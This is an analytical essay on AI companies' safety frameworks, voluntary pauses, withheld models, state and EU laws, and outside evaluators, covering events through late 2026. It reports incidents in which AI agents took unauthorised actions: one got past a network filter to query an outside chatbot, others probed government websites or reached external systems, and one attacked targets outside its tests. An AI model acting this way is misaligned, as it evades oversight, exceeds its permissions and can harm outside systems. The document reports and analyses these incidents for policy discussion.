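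Critics reply that if the company drops a promise once keeping it becomes expensive, the promise never bound it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, says he can recall only one case in which a company that promised to do something safe and expensive later did not back out when the time came to pay for it.

This verdict is right about the pause itself, which never stopped a training run or a release, but too strong for the policy as a whole. The prospect of a pause helped push Anthropic to finish its ASL-3 protections on time, and Anthropic counts this "forcing function" among the policy's successes. The old promise seems to have had an effect where Anthropic could meet the requirements at an acceptable commercial cost. Anthropic withdrew it before having to choose between state-level security and its competitive position.

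Anthropic withdrew the promise before any model had triggered a pause, and conceded that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". This was better than dropping the rule just before a release, but it means Anthropic gave up the promise because of a forecast about its rivals.

### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke a promise, though he accepts that it had technically reserved the right to change its policy. He gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance, but argues that people relied on the promise and that breaking it will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. Even if the promise was a bad one and Anthropic was right to abandon it, the company may still owe something to the people it misled.

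Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, takes a similar position. He considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. Yet he says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In one public exchange, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and dismissed the criticism as lazy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

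Habryka's conversations are one person's account, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, supports the general point. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas says that much of the first edition and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgement, including his own. This is strong evidence because Thomas supports version 3.0 and had little to gain from the admission. However, he thinks critics have taken Hubinger's remark out of context.

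Thomas also says that staff could see preliminary discussion of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Anthropic published two more editions that spring, and in the second it still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could have warned readers that it was reconsidering its best-known promise, even if it had not yet decided to change it. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the rewrite only shortly before publication.

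The promise may have benefited Anthropic while it was in place. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, says the company and its staff used it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider regulation. Thomas accepts that it played some part in recruitment. He disputes the claim about voluntary commitments, because he believes the voluntary rules were meant to show lawmakers what they could require.

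Anthropic broke no rule in the policy's text, since every edition allowed for amendment. But the company described the policy in ways that led people to expect more than the text guaranteed, and it benefited from those expectations. Those people can fairly describe what they experienced as a broken promise. The withdrawal also makes the new commitments in the appendix less valuable, because Anthropic can amend them in the same way. Mowshowitz would call them intentions, though he has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

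Chris Painter of METR worried more about losing a fixed point at which development might stop than about trust. He welcomed the new reports, but told TIME that without such a point, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. Under the old threshold, Anthropic would at least have had to make a visible decision on a particular day.

### What other developers did afterwards

GovAI had worried that other companies would follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments. Meta is the clearest candidate. Six weeks after version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, it dropped its promise to stop development, though the practical difference may be small. Anthropic's example may not have been the cause, because Meta had probably been working on its new framework for more than six weeks.

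Google DeepMind's April edition moved the other way in at least one respect, by adding a tier for less severe harm. OpenAI kept both its halt rule and its competitor clause, and slowed Astra's release without waiting for its rivals to do the same. That makes it harder to assume that a rival would never slow down, but one delay by a company still dealing with a serious incident doesn't show that OpenAI would have joined a pause that Anthropic began.

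## Pauses and withheld models that no threshold required

When Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026, it argued that a company achieves little by pausing alone. Six weeks later it announced that it was keeping its best model off the market. By December, both Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed training or releases several times, apparently without a capability threshold requiring it. These cases are the closest thing to a record of what developers do without a written rule.

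### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026) that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had assessed the model in all four of the policy's risk areas and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. For novel weapons, it expected the risk to stay low even if it sold the model to everyone. It was less comfortable about automated research. The model's gains were above trend, and Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up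 its research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Readers disagreed about what the footnote implied. In the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected to the conclusion that the policy had failed to restrain the release, arguing that the model posed a specific kind of danger that the policy was not about. This is true, since Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold. But the policy has a gap if it would have let Anthropic sell a model that the company considered too dangerous to sell. OpenAI's framework does cover cybersecurity, and under its wording the same model would probably have been rated High and might have been rated Critical.

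The policy did require a separate risk analysis of the new model, but its timing was disputed. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, another LessWrong post, argues that some partners had the model well before 7 April, so the analysis was late if their access counted as a public deployment.

In the announcement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that before a wider release it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to try them on a less risky model. It never intended to make the Preview itself generally available, but in June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class.

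Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially, in a reply to a critic on 21 October that Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. He wrote of the wait on Mythos, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

He counts the delay from February, when Anthropic first had the model. Its staff began using an early version on 24 February, about 15 weeks before the June release, but any model needs some testing before release. The delay was nine weeks if counted from 7 April, when Anthropic had a final version. Anthropic also had some income in the meantime, because partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once they had used their share of $100 million in free credits. The credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million if its prices included a profit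 margin.

His claim about the lead is still plausible. Constantin notes that in October Anthropic described GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, as nearly matching Mythos at cyber exploits. If reaching that level took about eight months from February, a 15-week wait used up nearly half of Anthropic's lead over GLM-5.3 in that skill.

### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped work again soon after restarting its large training run following the August pause. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents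 over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

A few days later, Reuters (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

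OpenAI could have justified both decisions under its framework, although neither needed a new classification and the reported reasons were an incident and a test result. The framework requires a Critical model to have adequate safeguards during development, and an agent slipping past a network filter is good evidence that the safeguards are inadequate. GPT-6.1 Astra would presumably have been Critical, like its predecessor. These decisions are therefore less clearly independent of thresholds than the withholding of Mythos Preview, whose developer said its policy was not the reason.

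The reported fault in GPT-6.1 Astra also resembles one that OpenAI had tolerated in Astra. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite AISI's finding that it sometimes attacked targets outside its test exercises. Before the end of the month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for acting outside its scope. The newer model may have been much worse. If it was not, OpenAI had raised its standard within weeks without changing its framework, most likely because of the September incident.

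### Anthropic's delays in the summer and autumn

Anthropic also paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

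On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

Anthropic disclosed its next delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

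Most people heard of the delay on 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the alignment of its models. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continued.

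Amodei said the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", according to a Reuters report published by CNA. This may be true in the narrow sense that nobody had stolen any model weights. But the October prospectus also disclosed that four Anthropic models had reached external computer systems during tests, and the year's incidents probably influenced how much security the company wanted.

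Amodei disclosed a pause in the general release of new frontier models in the same essay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his explanation that the classifiers meant to block misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei called these delays "costly" but did not quantify them in that passage.

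Finally, Anthropic will experiment with a waiting period. For the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before researchers use it to build its successor. The direct cost is probably small, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

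The table shows that these decisions depended little on written rules. Except in the Mythos Preview row, the third column records the basis the company and the press gave at the time.

| Decision | Stated reason | Rule invoked | Cost | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, 7 April | Ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws | None; Anthropic ruled out its policy as the cause | "Significant chunk" of a lead of several months | Yes; a model of the same class went on sale in June |
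| Anthropic pauses some training, disclosed around 31 August | Unauthorised actions by its models | None reported | Several weeks of training; about 150 engineers moved | Apparently, after several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its top models, late September | Agent got past a network filter | None reported | Lost training and research time, not quantified | Unclear |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | None reported | October release | Unclear; OpenAI still cited the decision in November |
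| Anthropic delays pretraining, disclosed 26 October | Protection of weights; alignment | None reported | At least six weeks | No; due to start in January |
| Anthropic pauses general releases, disclosed 30 November | Misuse classifiers not good enough | None reported | "Costly delays" | Not when announced |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, announced 30 November | Limit on AI improving itself | None reported | Two weeks' research use of each new frontier model | No; it is a trial |

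### Did thresholds make this restraint possible?

A defender of safety frameworks could still give thresholds some credit for these decisions, even though no threshold required them. Anthropic required safeguards to be ready before it released a Mythos-class model, which is the reasoning of an if-then commitment. It knew how to build classifiers partly because its biological threshold had required it to build some. Without that work, it might have had to sell the model without safeguards or not sell it at all. The security criteria for its reassigned engineers also seem to reflect a habit learned from years of writing down the conditions for work to proceed.

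In 2019, however, four years before the first frontier safety framework, OpenAI declined at first to release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it might be dangerous. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, so at least one of the people who later made these decisions was inclined to hold back a worrying model before any thresholds existed.

Incidents explain much of the timing. Anthropic's summer pause and OpenAI's September pause both came soon after models had done something their developers had not authorised. Incidents are a weaker explanation for Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, which came three months before the Hugging Face break-in. The company's leaders appear to have decided against selling the model simply because of what it could do.

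The pretraining delay is harder to classify. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its requirement for security that could withstand state attackers at the higher AI R&D threshold. That autumn, as it approached the revised threshold, it delayed training to protect its weights anyway. The old rule addressed the right problem and may have shaped how Anthropic's staff thought about it. But this pause lasts until the company is satisfied, rather than until it meets a written standard, as the old rule would have required.

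The companies seem to have decided whether and when to hold back mainly at their own discretion and in response to incidents, using some tests, staff and safeguards that came from their frameworks, so thresholds were secondary in these cases, though not irrelevant. Properly separating the effect of the frameworks from that of discretion and incidents would require seeing how a developer with no framework handled a similarly alarming model.

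One clear advantage of discretion was that it let Anthropic act on a danger its thresholds had missed. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for at least nine weeks, whereas OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying that it could not rule out a Critical capability. But outsiders can read OpenAI's halt rule and argue about whether the company obeyed it. If Anthropic's only condition for starting pretraining in January was that the company itself be satisfied, nobody can show that it started too early.

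### When announcing restraint pays

A delay counts as costly restraint only if the company loses more by it than it gains. Amodei acknowledges some of the gains. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. This, he says, makes rivals more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

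The newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software developer who is critical of Anthropic, argues that the pretraining delay deserves suspicion. Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk in an October filing, then to the public as leadership in a November essay, 11 days after its shares began trading. Nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The author still believes that Anthropic did move something in the schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is a good reason to believe the delay was real, and it makes the October filing better evidence than the November essay.

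According to the same article, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay came out. There are several reasons not to read that rise as a reward for slowing down.

- The index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them.
- Investors had known about the main delay since October, before the shares were listed.
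- The essay also contained good commercial news. Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic to replace outside software with its own, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day.
- Anthropic published research on breaking encryption at about the same time, as Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, points out.
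- The shares were volatile. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading and about $1.3 trillion by the time of the essay, a fall of roughly a third in less than two weeks.

The direct cost or benefit of a six-week delay can also hardly explain the size of the move. At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, a 7% move is about $90 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would have added 10% to revenue at a 50% margin, a six-week delay would cost about $390 million in profit.

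The share price is weak evidence against the fear that investors would punish any company that slowed down, because investors bought the shares after a prospectus had warned them about pauses. It doesn't show that restraint was profitable.

### Whether competition rules out a pause

Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* quotes Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who argued in February that a company would lose its credibility on risk if it stopped training while others went ahead. On 29 September, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that some analysts and experts believed no leading developer would slow down if doing so might give rivals an advantage. By then, OpenAI had paused its most capable models for the second time in two months.

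Competition does not rule out every unilateral pause. Amodei said that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic's six-week delay used up nearly half of it. Anthropic delayed even though, in Mowshowitz's view, it had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. It did have $131 billion on hand, which made a short delay much easier to afford.

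Competition may still rule out a long pause. Amodei continues to call stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time if AI cannot be built safely.

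Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, offered a more useful standard in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She describes pacing as developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, whether by choice or because they have to. By that standard, six weeks might be plenty or far too little, depending on how much work remains. Anthropic's promise to extend its delay will matter most if the security work is unfinished in January and a rival is about to release a better model.

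Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed parts of their work between August and November, so each lost less ground to the other than if it had slowed alone. They seem to have been reacting to similar incidents and public pressure rather than following an agreement. Neither held back a finished product to wait for the other. Anthropic released new Fable and Mythos models in November, weeks after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

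## Laws, auditors and other outside enforcement

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. Its law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), requires them to publish capability thresholds, which they choose themselves, and to follow them. A voluntary threshold can also gain some force without such a law. For example, investors can sue over false statements if a company repeats the threshold to them, and outsiders with enough access can report that the company ignored it.

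### California's SB 53

The Act applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, what it does about models that cross them, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of internal use.

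The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That is much lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries.

Under the Act, a developer may change its framework whenever it likes, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model under the new wording, and publish the change and its justification a few weeks later.

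When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe any part that outsiders played in them. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

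The definition of an incident is narrow, and most of its categories require that someone was hurt. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar one would seem to count only if it met all of those conditions.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the company is following its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Each of these violations carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework.

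### Europe and New York

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

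Under the Code, a developer decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable and goes ahead only if the model meets that standard. The developer still makes the judgement but has to explain it to a regulator. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers took effect in August 2026.

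New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed.

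### Fines compared with the cost of a delay

The earlier estimate of what a late release costs used an imaginary company with revenue of $1 billion a week, or $52 billion a year. A short delay cost it $40 million, a medium one $380 million and a long one $3.36 billion. The table compares those costs with the most the company could pay for ignoring a threshold to avoid the delay.

| Maximum penalty | Compared with the short delay | Middle case | Long delay |
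|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation: $1 million | 2.5% of the cost | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| New York, repeat violation: $3 million | 7.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| European Union, 3% of revenue: $1,560 million | 39 times the cost | 4.1 times | 46% |

A company that cared only about money would always pay California's $1 million fine rather than comply, even if it were certain to get caught. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $1.3 billion a week, the fine is roughly eight minutes of sales. Complying would make financial sense only if a court counted many violations, such as one for each day the model was on sale without the required safeguards. In the middle case, the court would need to count 380 violations.

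The European fine is large enough to affect a company's decision, but the company would multiply it by the chance of having to pay. If it put that chance at 10%, the expected fine would be $156 million, which is more than the short delay would cost but less than the middle one. An order to withdraw the model could cost more than the fine, because the company would lose European sales for as long as the order lasted.

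State fines are therefore a weak deterrent by themselves, but the laws may still work in other ways. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules would help anyone suing it over an injury, and many executives would not want a court to tell them they had broken the law.

Tying the penalty to a company's own words also has the bad side effect of making vague frameworks the safest legally. A company that says only that it "may consider" halting development, rather than promising to halt, doesn't break its word if it continues.

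### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required.

The dispute is about an extra rule in the framework that requires models with High cyber capability to have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The complainants read the rule literally. They say OpenAI had treated the model as High, so it needed those safeguards and had not put them in place.

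OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only when High cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and the Safety Advisory Group agreed. The company told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The complainants have the better case on the rule's wording, which doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading does fit the rule's purpose, because a model that loses track of its work after an hour is less likely to evade monitoring than one that can pursue a goal for days. But if OpenAI meant that, it could have amended the text before the release. SB 53 would have required it only to publish the change and give a reason.

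OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It rated the model High because it could not rule out a dangerous level of cyber skill. It then concluded from proxy tests that the model lacked long-range autonomy, while acknowledging that it had no definitive way to measure this. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber skill, it would have added the safeguards.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and there seems to have been no public ruling on the complaint. It is therefore still unclear how much freedom a developer has to interpret its own framework after the fact. If courts accept any reasonable reading, a company can often avoid being found in violation by pointing to a loosely worded phrase.

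California took OpenAI to court in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This accusation is much broader than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, and it may be easier to prove, because the state can point to what the models did without first settling the meaning of a sentence.

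### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has reduced its exposure to this kind of dispute by writing a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. In a footnote to its current Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats, and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. It wants to keep the policy focused on the worst risks without having to expand it to cover every legal duty.

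This makes practical sense because a single document would have to cover both an accident that injures 51 people and the loss of control over AI development, and because legal duties differ between jurisdictions.

But separate documents also let Anthropic choose which of its promises California can enforce. If the compliance framework is what counts under SB 53, breaking a promise that appears only in the scaling policy may not violate the duty to follow the framework. The ban on misleading statements might still apply, since the policy is a public statement of how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz concludes more broadly that a company can prepare one submission for the law and another "for real", and he doubts that future laws built on risk reports will avoid the problem.

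### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure how much enforceable content the frameworks contain. In December 2025 they scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion so that others could check their judgements.

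Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
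| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column is more informative than the low medians. A company can fairly object to the medians on the grounds that nobody knows how to run an AI laboratory like a nuclear plant, but that objection doesn't apply to measures a rival has already promised. The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies could borrow practices from older industries without new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

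All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would tolerate. Without such a statement, a regulator can judge the risk a company accepted only against the regulator's own preferences. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than for holding companies to account.

The researchers acknowledge that the scores have limits. The scores involve judgement, and they measure what a company has written, which may be better or worse than what it does. Companies also get credit for making a commitment, regardless of its quality. The scores go out of date quickly too. Anthropic's 34%, for example, was for a policy it rewrote two months later.

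### Outside review of Anthropic

Outsiders can check a vague promise more easily if they can see the evidence behind a decision. When Anthropic commissions an external review of a Risk Report, it gives the reviewers a version redacted only where the law requires it or where Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the redactions in the public version were justified.

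Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and by then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. A critical review could therefore embarrass the company but can't stop the decision. Anthropic says it is working towards having reviewers finish before the board and trust consider the report. It also commissions a roughly annual check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the check doesn't cover whether its decisions were right.

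Anthropic gave METR much wider access on 15 October 2026, after METR had already reviewed several Risk Reports. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier, and six of its staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams.

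Anthropic's employees may talk to these six as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction it thinks was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

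An earlier METR project shows both the value and the weakness of this approach. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of the findings. He conceded that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

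METR's work may have made it harder for Anthropic to delay declaring its AI R&D threshold met. Anthropic made that declaration five days later, though it had already warned investors that the threshold might be near. Readers of the public version have to trust METR on the numbers, which is better than having to trust Anthropic.

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is less obviously independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's staff may be candid, but their employer could lose a valuable partner if they judge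 Anthropic harshly.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four AI research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, but the terms were narrower than Altman had promised.

Apollo has the most clearly defined task. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees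 tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

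Critics said this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Informal conversations matter because assessors can't request documents about a problem they don't know exists. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

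Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI described METR's task in a footnote as "less expansive" than what METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the quoted words come from OpenAI itself. The article also says that after the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had only six days on site in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

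The tasks announced for the four do not include checking whether OpenAI has classified its models correctly. Their findings could still matter for thresholds, because whether a Critical model's safeguards are adequate depends partly on monitoring and alignment. But OpenAI alone decides whether a model is High or Critical. It can also end or narrow these arrangements. OpenAI links them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the leading developers agreed in September to outside assessment, but that accord is voluntary.

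### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Even a perfect audit would check a company only against its own rules. In his 22 November essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits that none of them would cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. He suggested basing those limits partly on perplexity.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that came next. Suppose it gave the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Their product is 1/16, and the fourth root of that, their geometric mean, is 1/2. Perplexity is one divided by this mean, so here it is 2, as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

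OpenAI tracks the logarithm of this number on text it has kept out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. OpenAI says that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more between 0.7 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, the average probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4, and would reach 50% at a score of about 0.69. Small changes in the score can evidently accompany very large changes in what a model can do.

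Such a measure, unlike a limit on computing power, still works when algorithms improve, because two equally good predictors get the same score even if one took less computing power to train.

Comparing scores between laboratories is much harder. Companies test on different texts, and computer code, for instance, is easier to predict than poetry. They also divide text into tokens differently, which can change the score even when two models predict equally well. Suppose one company splits a document into 1,000 tokens and its model scores 0.70, so the logarithms add up to 700. If a rival splits the same document into 800 tokens and its model predicts it equally well, the total is still 700, but the score is 700 ÷ 800 = 0.875. Only the first company would have crossed a shared limit of 0.8.

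The companies could fix this problem by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would still have to agree on a secret test text that none of them had trained on, and let someone else run the test. Pachocki believes labs can find ways to compare their models if they commit to transparency, according to Mint's *Explained*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't think the current scores are directly comparable.

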